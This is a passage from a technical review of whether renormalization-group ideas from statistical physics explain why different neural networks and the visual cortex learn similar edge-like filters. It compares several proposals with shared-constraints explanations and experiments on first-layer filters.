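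Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, point out that using the same procedure to remove spins from a two-dimensional Ising lattice produces an exact description with long-range couplings. Cutting off those couplings by hand makes the description local again, but the description then no longer preserves the observables exactly. The physicist Leo Kadanoff instead grouped the spins into blocks, for example of 2 × 2, and represented each block by one new spin. Even for a system this simple, physicists have to choose how to coarse-grain.

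The two-dimensional model also has a phase transition, which occurs at $J\approx0.4407$ on a square lattice. Weaker couplings flow to the disordered fixed point, stronger ones flow to the ordered fixed point, and a system exactly at the transition flows to a third fixed point between them.

That fixed point determines the critical exponents. Let $t$ be the small relative distance from the critical temperature, and let $\xi$ be the correlation length, the distance over which spins fluctuate together. An RG step that enlarges the lattice spacing by a factor $b$ multiplies $t$ by some power $b^y$. It also divides $\xi$ by $b$, if one measures $\xi$ in lattice spacings, so

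$$\xi(t)=b\,\xi(b^y t).$$

If we choose $b$ so that $b^yt=1$, then $\xi(1)$ on the right is a fixed number of lattice spacings, so $\xi\propto t^{-1/y}$. The exponent depends only on how fast $t$ grows near the fixed point. In the two-dimensional Ising model $y=1$, so halving the distance from the critical temperature doubles the correlation length. In three dimensions $1/y$ is about 0.63, so halving the distance multiplies $\xi$ by about 1.55.

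All systems that flow to the same fixed point share these exponents and form a universality class, but their transitions can occur at different couplings. The Ising transition occurs at $J\approx0.2747$ on a triangular lattice and at 0.4407 on a square one, yet the magnetization vanishes with an exponent of 1/8 on both. In three dimensions that exponent is about 0.33. Water and carbon dioxide have the same exponent because fluids belong to the class of the three-dimensional Ising model.

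A system's universality class depends on only a few of its properties. *Absolute abstraction* (Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues, 2024) lists symmetries and conservation laws, the dimension of space, and the dimensionality of the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the phases. For example, spins that can point anywhere in three-dimensional space have a larger symmetry than up-or-down spins, and their magnetization exponent in three dimensions is about 0.37. The range of interaction also matters. *Universality of Deep Neural Network Lottery Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that long-range interactions can give even a one-dimensional system a phase transition, which the chain above lacks.

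A proposal about neural networks should therefore identify something that flows, a fixed point it flows to, and a measurable quantity that different networks come to share. The proposals differ widely on all three.

### Depth as coarse-graining

The layers of a deep network look like natural candidates for RG steps, since later units combine the outputs of earlier ones and respond to larger regions of the input. Mehta and Schwab tried to make the comparison exact for restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has visible units $v_i$, which hold the data, and hidden units $h_j$. Its energy function is

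$$E(v,h)=\sum_j b_jh_j+\sum_{ij}v_iw_{ij}h_j+\sum_i c_iv_i,$$

and configurations have probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Training adjusts the biases $b_j$ and $c_i$ and the weights $w_{ij}$ so that the visible units follow the distribution of the data as closely as possible. The hidden units of one trained RBM can then supply data for another, and a stack built in this way is a deep belief network.

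Kadanoff had developed a variational form of RG in which a function $T(v,h)$ couples the original spins $v$ to new, coarser spins $h$. Summing over the original spins gives the new Hamiltonian $H'$:

$$e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)} .$$

Mehta and Schwab set $T(v,h)=-E(v,h)+H(v)$, where $H$ now describes the data. The two copies of $H$ cancel, and the right-hand side becomes $\sum_ve^{-E(v,h)}$, which is the RBM's unnormalized probability for the hidden configuration $h$. So the coarse-grained spins and the RBM's hidden units have the same Hamiltonian.

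The algebra is correct, but it holds for untrained weights as well as trained ones, because the definition of $T$ makes it true. Training matters for a further condition. Kadanoff's transformation preserves the free energy, $-\log\sum_ve^{-H(v)}$, exactly if

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}=1\quad\text{for every }v,$$

and an RBM that reproduced the data distribution perfectly would satisfy this. Yet the condition only says that $e^{T}$ is a conditional probability distribution for $h$ given $v$. Hidden spins set by coin flips would satisfy it too, and they would carry no information about the original spins at all. Something beyond the identity has to make the hidden units represent large-scale structure.

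Mehta and Schwab trained a deep belief network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a 40 × 40 Ising lattice at $J=0.408$, slightly on the disordered side of the transition. They didn't use convolution, so the network's architecture didn't encode which spins were neighbours. Each hidden unit nevertheless came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, much as in Kadanoff's scheme. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the rough outlines of individual samples.

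These features emerged in training, but the data and the objective can account for them. Mehta and Schwab added an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, and chose its strength so that units couldn't connect to everything. In the Ising model nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a unit limited to a few connections does best to connect to neighbours. This is close to the efficient-coding argument for local filters. Mehta and Schwab also trained on only one kind of system. To show universality, they would have had to start from systems with different microscopic details and check that the deeper layers became more alike.

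Within two years, according to Schwab and Mehta's *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016), Henry Lin and Max Tegmark had claimed that the mapping was invalid and offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta replied that the claim came from misunderstanding Kadanoff's procedure. The final version of the criticized paper, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), makes a broader objection, which the reply does not settle. To apply RG, one must specify which properties of the system are of interest, and in physics these are nearly always the large-scale ones. To predict whether a liquid will burn a finger, for example, one can discard the positions of its molecules and keep the temperature. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick therefore compare RG to supervised learning, where the task determines which information to keep, and deny that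 it has much to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data.

Mehta and Schwab conceded that in a supervised setting the task determines what counts as relevant, and they confined their claim to unsupervised training. That case is harder for them to defend, because nothing in unsupervised training specifies that large-scale properties are the ones to preserve.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also worked out a flow for a toy model of images. An image is a brightness field $\phi$, and $\hat\phi(\mathbf q)$ is its Fourier transform at spatial frequency $\mathbf q$. Up to constant factors, the Hamiltonian is

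$$H=\int\left(y_0+y_1q^2+y_2q^4+\cdots\right)|\hat\phi(\mathbf q)|^2\,d^2q ,$$

where $q$ is the length of $\mathbf q$, so the later parameters matter mainly for fine detail.

Averaging over blocks of $b\times b$ pixels and rescaling changes the parameters to

$$y_i'=b^{\,2-2i}\,y_i .$$

With $b=2$, each step multiplies $y_0$ by 4, leaves $y_1$ unchanged and divides $y_2$ by 4. After three steps, $y_2$ is 64 times smaller. Two collections of images that differ only in $y_2$ and later parameters soon look the same, so a classifier that needs only the coarse-grained image can ignore those parameters.

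RG works here as its proponents want, with a definite coarse-graining and a definite list of what becomes irrelevant. But it acts on the images and involves no network. The images are also Gaussian and have no edges, because every term in this Hamiltonian is quadratic in $\phi$. The model therefore cannot explain why a network would learn edge detectors rather than detectors for spots or gratings.

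### Pruning as a flow through weight space

Redman and colleagues applied RG to iterative magnitude pruning, in which researchers train a network, remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes, retrain what is left, and repeat. This is the usual way to find a "winning ticket", a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone to the same accuracy as the full network. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that large networks contain such subnetworks. Winning tickets found on one task often work on related tasks, which Redman and colleagues compare with universality in physics.

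They map a unit's activation to a spin, a weight to a coupling constant, and the loss function, which training minimizes, to the Hamiltonian. A round of pruning changes the weights as an RG step changes the couplings. To show that pruning qualifies as an RG scheme, they define a projection operator from the old activations to the new ones and check that it meets three requirements from the physics literature: it is never negative, it respects the system's symmetry, and it sums to 1.

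These requirements do not exclude much. If the order of the training data is fixed, the old network determines the new activations, and any deterministic map gives an operator that is non-negative and sums to 1. Redman and colleagues argue that pruning meets the symmetry requirement because it preserves the form of the activations. An ordinary training update would also pass this check, though it is not normally regarded as coarse-graining. Pruning also gives the system no obvious length scale, because it removes connections rather than merging units into larger ones.

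The measurements are more informative than the formal argument. Redman and colleagues studied three versions of ResNet-50, an image network with four main blocks of layers. All three were pre-trained on ImageNet, one with labels and two with the self-supervised methods simCLR and MoCo, which need no labels. For each block, they tracked its share $M_i$ of all the weights that survived pruning and estimated an eigenvalue $\lambda_i=M_i(t+1)/M_i(t)$ from successive pruning rounds $t$. A value above 1 would make the corresponding direction relevant.

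| Pre-training | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| simCLR | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| MoCo | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

The three rows agree closely, and Redman and colleagues place the three networks in one universality class. They also compared ResNets of different depths. In those with 14 to 44 layers, most parts of the first stage had eigenvalues between 1.05 and 1.08, and a few had values close to 1.

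However, these numbers cannot be eigenvalues in the strict sense. The $M_i$ are shares of a total, so when some rise, others must fall, and values both above and below 1 are expected. A share that grew by 13% every round would be eight times as large after 17 rounds and would eventually exceed the whole, so constant growth can only approximate part of the pruning run. In RG, relevance refers to behaviour near a fixed point, but Redman and colleagues estimated their ratios along the run without locating one.

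Another problem with an eigenvalue is that it depends on how many weights each round removes. The slides for the published version, *Universality of Winning Tickets* (2022), avoid this by defining relevance by the sign of an exponent that does not depend on the amount of compression. The exponent $y$ plays the same role for a magnet. Unlike the growth factor $b^y$, it does not depend on the size of the blocks.

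Even a perfect version of the table would not establish the cause of the agreement, because all three networks had the same architecture and the same training images. Redman and colleagues themselves suggest that the agreement may arise because the first blocks learn the low-level statistics of natural images. This is the shared-constraints explanation, with pruning used to measure the result.

*How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, comes closest to deriving a visual feature. Earlier work had found that pruning a fully connected image network produces local receptive fields, although the architecture doesn't favour nearby pixels. The 2024 paper showed that this requires non-Gaussian input, such as images with sharp edges. It also proposed a feedback loop in which each round of pruning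 makes the network's internal representations less Gaussian, which strengthens localization in the next round.

If that is right, pruning moves away from the Gaussian, the opposite of repeated addition. In RG terms, non-Gaussian structure would be relevant under pruning, as an account of edge detectors requires. But the explanation depends on the higher-order statistics of the images, as ICA does. It also covers only localization, so orientation and band-pass tuning would need a further argument.

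### Representations of ever broader data

Orientale Caputo and colleagues found a fixed point and proved that it is unique. They argue that earlier comparisons between network depth and the renormalization group left out the rescaling step. In their version, depth removes detail, and training on a broader range of data adds new information that restores the description to its original size.

They describe a hidden layer with a probability distribution over strings of $n$ binary features, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$, ordered from broadest to most detailed.

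1. Add a new, broadest feature that is on or off with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. With probability $\alpha$, reset the whole string to zeros. The value of $\alpha$ keeps the entropy, and hence the average cost of encoding an item, the same as before.
3. Drop the most detailed feature.

For a fixed $\alpha$, repeating the step gives a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain can reach any string from any other, so repeated steps lead to the same distribution from every starting point, and another step leaves that distribution unchanged. With two features and $\alpha=0.2$, the distribution gives probability 0.44 to the string 00, 0.24 to 10, and 0.16 each to 01 and 11. The strings 01 and 11 are equally likely because the probability depends only on the position of the most detailed feature that is switched on.

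Orientale Caputo and colleagues connect this fixed point with a distribution called the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a string falls exponentially with its level of detail. The result does not depend on the data because the transformation does not use the data. Each new feature takes either of its two values with equal probability, regardless of the images. Whether real networks follow such a rule has to be tested empirically.

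To test it, they trained deep belief networks and autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) on increasingly varied images, starting with one handwritten digit and moving on to all ten digits, letters and pictures of clothing. They then measured the mismatch between the hidden layer's distribution and the predicted one. In autoencoders with 12 binary features at the bottleneck, the mismatch fell with more layers and with broader data. With six layers and the broadest data, the ten most frequent 12-bit strings were the ten the theory predicted.

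The deep belief networks gave more mixed results. At a given depth, the mismatch first fell as the data broadened, then rose again. Much longer training made the representations collapse onto one or two states. Orientale Caputo and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the networks' limited capacity.

Some of the agreement could also come from fitting. Nobody knows in advance which unit represents the broadest feature, so a program searches for the ordering that agrees best with the theory, and 12 features have about 479 million orderings. The program also fits one parameter of the target distribution. It treats every network the same way, so fitting alone should not produce the trend with depth and breadth, but it does make any single match weaker evidence. As depth and breadth grew, the fitted parameter moved towards the value at which the fixed point becomes a uniform distribution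 over all strings, which independent fair coin flips would also produce.

If the theory is entirely correct, two networks would use their codes with the same frequencies, but the codes could still stand for different things. One network's broadest feature might separate indoor from outdoor scenes while the other's separates faces from text. The weights that connect a code to images determine what it means. Orientale Caputo and colleagues state this, and contrast their approach with work on whether a representation encodes edges or faces. They also say that edges belong to shallow layers, and that they could not reliably estimate the distributions for the shallower layers of their deep belief networks.

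### Learning curves

The most complete RG calculation for networks concerns how error falls as training data increase. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from the observation that error often follows a power law in the amount of data, and that the law's form changes little with architecture. They say nobody has a precise notion of scale for networks comparable to distance in a magnet, so they construct one.

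They treat a trained network as a random function $f$, because random noise in training leads to a different function each time. If the layers are infinitely wide, $f$ is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel specifies how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together. Its eigenfunctions, numbered $k=1,2,3,\dots$, are patterns of output that the network learns with increasing difficulty. The share of pattern $k$ that the average network picks up is

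$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/P},$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples, $\kappa$ sets the noise in training, and $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue that falls as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the reset probability above.) The network has half learned a pattern when $\lambda_k=\kappa/P$. With $\alpha=0.2$, $\kappa=4$ and 1,000 examples, this happens at about $k=100$, and doubling the data moves the threshold to about 177.

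The number $k$ takes the place of spatial frequency in a magnet. An RG step averages over the patterns with the largest $k$, which the network is least likely to learn, and then rescales $k$ so that the remaining patterns fill the original range. Finite width and changes to the loss function add an interaction of strength $U$ between patterns. Peraza Coppola and colleagues derived how $U$ and the ratio $P/\kappa$ change under repeated steps. Both are relevant, and the fixed point is the Gaussian process with $U=0$.

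The calculation had to depart from textbook RG because interactions between patterns are not local. As a result, an interaction has a range of possible growth exponents, rather than the single exponent that is normal in physics. In the case the paper treats most fully, the exponents run from $1+2\alpha$ to $2+2\alpha$, so the interaction grows throughout the range.

Universality appears with large amounts of data. With more data, the network can learn more patterns, which leaves fewer unlearnable ones to average over, so the flow stops sooner, before $U$ has grown much. Two networks with different values of $U$ therefore approach the same learning curve. For $\alpha=0.2$ and a target function whose strength also falls off slowly, the error eventually decreases as $P^{-1/6}$. The relative correction due to $U$ decreases at the same rate, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it only by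 a factor of about three. In numerical simulations of the model, the RG formula predicted the remaining error better than the pure Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it.

The interaction $U$ grows under coarse-graining, and networks become alike because additional data stop the flow earlier. In the theory of the strong nuclear force, physicists call this kind of growth asymptotic freedom. Water and carbon dioxide, by contrast, resemble each other because their molecular differences shrink under coarse-graining.

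The exponent of the learning curve is also a poor guide to features. It depends on $\alpha$, which comes from the data and the architecture, so networks share the exponent only if they already have the same $\alpha$. At the fixed point, the architecture and the inputs determine the kernel before training begins. The network can then fit its targets while its features barely change, a regime known as lazy learning. If training makes networks converge on the same features, it must do so away from this fixed point.

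### Whether any of these flows yields an edge detector

| Proposal | What flows | Fixed point | What becomes universal | Feature obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab | distribution of activity, layer by layer | none identified for the trained network | not tested across systems | local blocks of spins, with an L1 penalty |
| Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick | parameters of an image distribution | a simple Gaussian one | coarse-grained image statistics | none |
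| Redman and colleagues | weights under pruning | none located | how surviving weights shift between blocks | none; later work found local receptive fields for non-Gaussian input |
| Orientale Caputo and colleagues | distribution of hidden codes | related to the Hierarchical Feature Model | frequencies of codes | none |
| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | noise and interaction strengths | Gaussian process | exponent of the learning curve | none |

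None of these proposals derives an oriented edge detector. The two that produce a local feature get it from correlated or non-Gaussian data together with pressure towards few connections. The two that identify a fixed point for networks predict quantities that do not describe what an individual unit responds to, so two networks could match in either quantity and still have no filters in common.

Greenspan and colleagues, who want to use RG to interpret trained networks, are cautious about how much of the physics carries over. They write that there is no fundamental reason why the space of descriptions of networks must have the fixed-point structure that universality requires. Even if it does, it is unclear how close a network must come to a fixed point to belong to its class, or whether further training or different settings would move it out of that class. They think the infinite-width limit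 is one case where genuine universality might hold. They also expect that even a coarse description of a real network may need many features, whereas a few numbers are enough to describe a fluid near its critical point.

Their own research programme does not require fixed points. They expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only noise, so they propose stopping at the scale where one measures something of interest, such as task performance. Whether a feature is relevant then depends on that measurement. In the same network, an edge detector could be relevant for telling a cat from a dog but irrelevant for telling day from night.

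## What would tell the two explanations apart

In both explanations, some details can vary without changing the result. The systems share the relevant parameters in a renormalization-group explanation, and the data, objective, architecture and training method in a shared-constraints explanation.

The explanations therefore conflict only where one makes a claim that the other denies. Philosophers have argued over a similar question in physics, about whether the explanation lies in the properties that systems share or in the irrelevance of everything else.

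### Minimal models in physics

A lattice gas is a computer model in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid according to a simple rule. Averages over many particles reproduce how real fluids flow, including the parabolic profile of momentum across a pipe, even though no real fluid looks like this. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) asked how such a simplified model, which they call a minimal model, can explain anything about a real fluid.

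Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains large-scale flow in real fluids because physicists can show that the details separating it from those fluids are irrelevant to the flow. They reject the usual answer, which is that the model explains the flow because it has certain features in common with the fluid. Physicists use RG to show that the details are irrelevant and to find what the systems in one universality class share, which for fluids is locality, conservation laws and symmetry. Batterman and Rice argue that merely listing these features doesn't explain why the behaviour requires them, why the other details don't matter, or why such different systems share them.

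Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) raises three objections. First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to one universality class, the fluid should explain the model equally well, but scientists don't explain a simple model by a complicated fluid. Second, flowing to the same fixed point is also a feature that all members of the class share, so the proposal may become the common-features account it was meant to replace. Third, a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody has explained why the fluid has that symmetry.

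*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers the first objection by distinguishing a pattern that recurs across many systems from the behavior of any one system. Batterman and Rice want to explain the pattern. They don't claim that the lattice gas explains any particular fluid, so the asymmetry does not arise. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) responds to the demand for common features by asking why dimension and symmetry are the ones that matter. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation for a whole material. Even if it produced the right critical exponent, Fisher wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". By that standard, training a hundred networks and finding the same filters in all of them would show that the pattern exists but not explain it.

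Lange's second objection seems right, but it barely weakens Batterman and Rice's position, since they can accept that the members of a universality class share a fixed point and still insist that someone has to show it. More important for neural networks, an explanation can meet Batterman's demand without RG. Bell and Sejnowski's analysis shows, without any coarse-graining, why the covariance of photographs can't select edge filters but their non-Gaussian structure can. Proving some details irrelevant is therefore not enough to make something an RG explanation.

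### Efficient coding as another kind of explanation

In 2014, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta applied the idea of minimal models to V1. She argued that the Gabor function can explain a neuron's behaviour by showing what the neuron's response is good for. She calls models used in this way I-minimal, where the I stands for both "interpretative" and "informational". Her view conflicts with that of many philosophers of neuroscience, who hold that a model explains a neuron's behaviour only if its parts correspond to parts of the biological mechanism. The Gabor function does not meet this condition, because none of its parameters stands for a synapse or a cell.

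One of Chirimuuta's examples is normalization, the pooled division by which V1 neurons adjust to contrast. Researchers have also found it in the retina, in auditory cortex and in the olfactory systems of invertebrates, and several different biophysical mechanisms carry it out. Chirimuuta compares these systems to a universality class because many physically different circuits obey one equation. But she gives a shared-constraints explanation, as neuroscientists do, attributing the recurrence of normalization to the circuits' similar computational needs. Neuroscientists have no derivation for normalization like the one that shows why microscopic details don't matter in phase transitions.

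For the Gabor function she uses an argument that John Daugman made in 1985. A filter cannot be arbitrarily precise about both the position and the spatial frequency of a pattern. In one dimension, if $\Delta x$ is the spread of the squared filter and $\Delta f$ the spread of its squared spectrum, then

$$\Delta x\,\Delta f\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4\pi}\approx0.08 .$$

A filter with a spread of 0.1 degrees of visual angle must have a frequency spread of at least 0.8 cycles per degree. A Gabor function with a complex wave in place of its cosine reaches this limit exactly. Chirimuuta points out that this explanation supports the prediction that if V1 had no use for information about spatial frequency, its receptive fields should minimize uncertainty about position alone.

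The limit in Daugman's argument is the same for every width and frequency. A blob and a filter with ten stripes satisfy it equally well, so the argument can't explain the range of shapes that Ringach measured. It also gives the same optimal filters whatever images an animal sees, whereas sparse coding gives different filters for different images. Changing the input would therefore help to decide between these two efficient-coding explanations.

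### Convergence and parallelism

"Shared constraints" covers causes that an experimenter can change separately. Biologists distinguish two ways in which species come to resemble each other. In convergence, unrelated species reach a similar trait from different starting points because they face similar selection pressures. The textbook example is the camera eye of vertebrates and octopuses. In parallelism, related species reach a similar trait from a similar starting point, often through the same genes. For example, marine sticklebacks colonized many lakes, and several lake populations separately lost their pelvic spines through deletions in the same stretch of DNA, which controls the gene *Pitx1*.

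The two are hard to tell apart. *What is parallelism?* reviews four criteria for distinguishing them and finds problems with each. It also points out that biologists have often drawn conclusions about both traits and genes from evidence about traits alone. Even the camera eye is a mixed case, because vertebrates and cephalopods both use the gene *Pax6* in building their eyes.

For neural networks, the data and the objective correspond to selection pressure, and the architecture and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) to inherited machinery. Two image classifiers may have similar filters because they learned from similar photographs, or because their designers copied the same optimizer and the use of small convolutional filters from earlier networks. The similarity between AlexNet and the macaque looks more like convergence, except that AlexNet's local connections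 were inspired by the brain.

Some design choices could be classed as part of either the objective or the wiring. Mehta and Schwab's penalty on large weights, which helped make their hidden units local, is formally a term in the objective but acts as a limit on the wiring. The effect of changing such a penalty is therefore not evidence about the objective in general.

### Predictions for five interventions

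The table is this report's own reconstruction of what each explanation implies, and each entry assumes that everything it doesn't mention stays fixed. "Same filters" means filters with the same distribution of shapes, where shape is measured by a filter's widths divided by its stripe period. A uniform change in size therefore doesn't count as a difference.

| Intervention | Shared data and objective (convergence) | Shared architecture and optimizer (parallelism) | RG flow |
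|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | same filters, if the objective has few good solutions | same filters, if the machinery strongly limits the outcome | same filters |
| Altered input statistics | filters change when the change affects structure that the objective uses | little change | same filters if the change is irrelevant; a different class if it is relevant |
| Altered labels or objective | filters change, unless both tasks reward the same image structure | little change | depends on whether the task defines what is relevant |
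| Altered architecture | same filters, if the new network can form them | filters change | same filters, unless the change affects a relevant property such as dimension, symmetry or the range of connections |
| Altered optimizer | same filters, if it finds equally good solutions | filters may change | same filters, if the optimizer is an irrelevant detail |

The first row can't separate the explanations, because both the shared-statistics and RG explanations predict that the seed should not matter. A ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, whose position depends on the bowl's shape. Training can likewise reach the same solution from different initial weights, with the data, objective and architecture determining what that solution is. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle attributes agreement between networks to the difficulty of the task, because harder tasks leave fewer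 solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns this principle into theorems.

A minimum of the loss is a fixed point of training, since further training leaves the weights there unchanged, but that does not make it a fixed point of the renormalization group (RG). Training changes one system over time without changing the scale of description, whereas an RG step changes the scale and compares the descriptions of different systems. Many processes, such as a thermostat regulating temperature, settle into a stable state without involving RG.

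Insensitivity to width, the number of units in a layer, can also be explained in two ways. If each unit adds up many independent random weights, the central limit theorem makes the exact distribution of those weights unimportant. This is real universality, but it applies to the network at the start of training. A wide network may also learn the same filters as a narrow one because both have enough units to represent the useful structure in the images. Greenspan and colleagues treat width, learning rate and initialization as control parameters that help select a regime, and deny that they are directions of coarse-graining. A plot in which some feature levels off as width grows therefore does not by itself show an RG flow.

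The second and fourth rows are more useful, especially together. Filters that stay the same when the images change fit both parallelism and RG, and filters that stay the same when the architecture changes fit both convergence and RG. An experimenter could train four networks, pairing each of two architectures with each of two image collections. The filters should group by image collection if shared data are responsible, and by architecture if shared machinery is responsible. If the differences in both are irrelevant in the RG sense, all four networks should learn the same filters.

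Even agreement among all four would not rule out the shared-constraints explanation, because two collections of photographs can differ in many ways and still both contain edges. The experimenter has to remove the structure that explanation depends on. Scrambling the phases of the images removes the edges while keeping the power spectrum. If networks of both architectures still learned the usual edge filters from the scrambled images, that would be strong evidence against the efficient-coding derivations.

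Each side can also explain away an unfavorable result. If the filters change, a defender of RG can say that the new images belong to another universality class. If the filters stay the same, a defender of shared constraints can say that the old and new images still share the properties that matter. Neither reply is very convincing unless its author named the relevant statistics, or the properties that matter, before the experiment.

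### What an RG explanation has to add

An RG explanation must specify a coarse-graining: what gets averaged, along which scale, and what counts as nearby. In a magnet, nearby spins are close in space. In a network, two units might count as near each other because they respond to neighbouring pixels or because their activities are similar, and Greenspan and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce descriptions too tangled to interpret. Batterman points out that the choice of averaging rule hardly matters for phase transitions, so one check is whether a second reasonable rule gives the same exponents. A supposedly universal quantity that depends on the pruning schedule, for instance, would fail this check.

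Batterman objects to calculations that start from a simplified Hamiltonian containing only the system's dimension and symmetry, because such a Hamiltonian already omits the microscopic differences and so assumes the universality it should explain. Likewise, a calculation that starts from an idealized network needs a further argument that real networks flow to that idealization.

Edge detectors are especially hard for RG to explain if depth is the scale. If each layer is one RG step, differences between networks should shrink from layer to layer, so networks should agree most in their deepest layers. But the Gabor-like filters are in the first layer, after at most one step. Strong agreement there and weaker agreement in deeper layers would count against this version of RG. Its proponents would then need another scale, perhaps one defined on the images themselves.

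The renormalization explanation also needs a fixed point, and for edge detectors that fixed point has to preserve higher-order structure, which the Gaussian does not. Similar exponents in different systems don't establish that the systems share a fixed point. Batterman reproduces measurements that give an exponent of 0.35 for the density difference in carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.359 for the order parameter of superfluid helium, and he places all three in one class. Physicists now assign helium to a different class, with a different fixed point, because its order parameter has two components instead of one. The best current values are about 0.326 for the fluids and 0.349 for helium.

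The decay of perturbations would be much more persuasive evidence for renormalization-style universality. Suppose two networks trained on different images differ by 0.8 in some measured statistic, another pair differs by 0.2, and each coarse-graining step halves the difference. After five steps, the differences are 0.025 and about 0.006. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against the number of steps, the differences form two parallel straight lines, and their slope gives the exponent of the irrelevant perturbation. A shared-constraints explanation gives no reason to expect a common rate of decay.

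Decay alone is too easy to produce, however, because a layer that outputs zero for every image removes all differences between datasets. The same coarse-graining must also enlarge some other perturbation, as repeated addition enlarges the mean while it shrinks the skewness. A proponent who predicts in advance which perturbations will grow and which will shrink makes a claim that could easily turn out to be false.

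Finally, the networks must converge even though their inputs have different statistics. Kadanoff's definition of universality, which Batterman adopts, suggests how to test this gradually. Kadanoff imagined a parameter $\lambda$ that turns one magnet into another, for example by strengthening the coupling between spins that are not immediate neighbours. Within a universality class, the magnetization keeps the same functional form $m_0$ as $\lambda$ changes:

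$$M=a\,m_0(bh,\,c\varepsilon),$$

where $h$ is the external magnetic field and $\varepsilon$ the relative distance from the critical temperature. Only the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on $\lambda$.

For a network, $\lambda$ could be the share of training images drawn from a second collection with different statistics. If the difference is irrelevant in the RG sense, the filters might change size as $\lambda$ grows, but their shapes should stay the same after enough coarse-graining. If the filters depend directly on the image statistics, their shapes should usually drift as the mixture changes, though not necessarily smoothly. Lufkin and colleagues found that a network switches from localized filters to waves as the kurtosis of its inputs rises, and their analysis involves no RG flow. A plateau followed by a sudden change would therefore favour RG only if measurements also showed that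 the difference between the collections decays under coarse-graining.

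## Image networks trained with altered labels and altered statistics

Experiments that alter the labels or the images mostly suggest that image networks learn similar first-layer filters because of the statistics of the images. If networks learned these filters because they help recognize objects, training on labels unrelated to the objects should make the filters less similar across networks. If the filters come from image statistics, they should still appear when the labels are meaningless but change when the images change.

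### The energy profile of a first layer

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how closely first layers agree. They took patches the size of one filter from the training images and computed the patches' principal components $u_1,u_2,\dots$, which for natural images are close to gratings. Coarse gratings carry most of the variance and fine ones very little. The energy profile of a layer with filters $w_1,\dots,w_K$ gives its sensitivity to each component:

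$$e_i^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (w_k^\top u_i)^2 .$$

This is essentially the total sensitivity $S(k)$ defined earlier, averaged over the filters and with principal components instead of gratings. Two layers are similar by this measure if their profiles correlate strongly.

Random starting weights are not biased toward any component, so an untrained layer has a roughly flat profile. After training, the profile peaked at intermediate spatial frequencies and was low at both ends. Most of the comparisons used VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional image classifier, and the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), and CelebA (photographs of faces).

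| Correlation between energy profiles | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Changing the seed hardly affects the profile, and even changing the architecture leaves most of it intact. The plotted profiles, which are flat before training and peaked afterwards, are better evidence that training changed the layer than the last row is. A flat profile has no shape, so its correlation with any other profile is mostly chance.

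The profile, like $S(k)$, doesn't change when the filters are rotated into mixtures of one another, so matching profiles don't show that two layers both contain oriented filters. VGG11's filters are also only 3 × 3 pixels, which is large enough for an edge or a thin bar but hardly for the Gaussian envelope of a Gabor function.

### Random labels and random filters

In the random-label experiment, each image got a random class, so a picture of a frog was as likely to be labeled "truck" as a picture of a truck was. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing the training images, because no filter helps it recognize categories that don't exist. Yet the networks learned nearly the same profile as they had from the true labels.

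Chowers and Weiss also tested whether a network needs the profile. They froze the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10. Freezing mattered less in deeper networks, and in the deepest ones the loss and accuracy on both training and new images were almost the same as with a trained first layer. Later layers can make up for a poor choice of filters because a patch of 3 × 3 colour pixels contains only 27 numbers, and 64 random filters preserve nearly all the information in them.

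The frozen networks trained about as well on true labels without a whitened first layer. This is evidence against the argument that whitening makes images easier to tell apart and so helps with both memorizing and recognition. There is no reason to expect that good weights found by a method other than gradient descent would have the same profile. The finding fits poorly with the contravariance principle, which attributes agreement between networks to the difficulty of their task.

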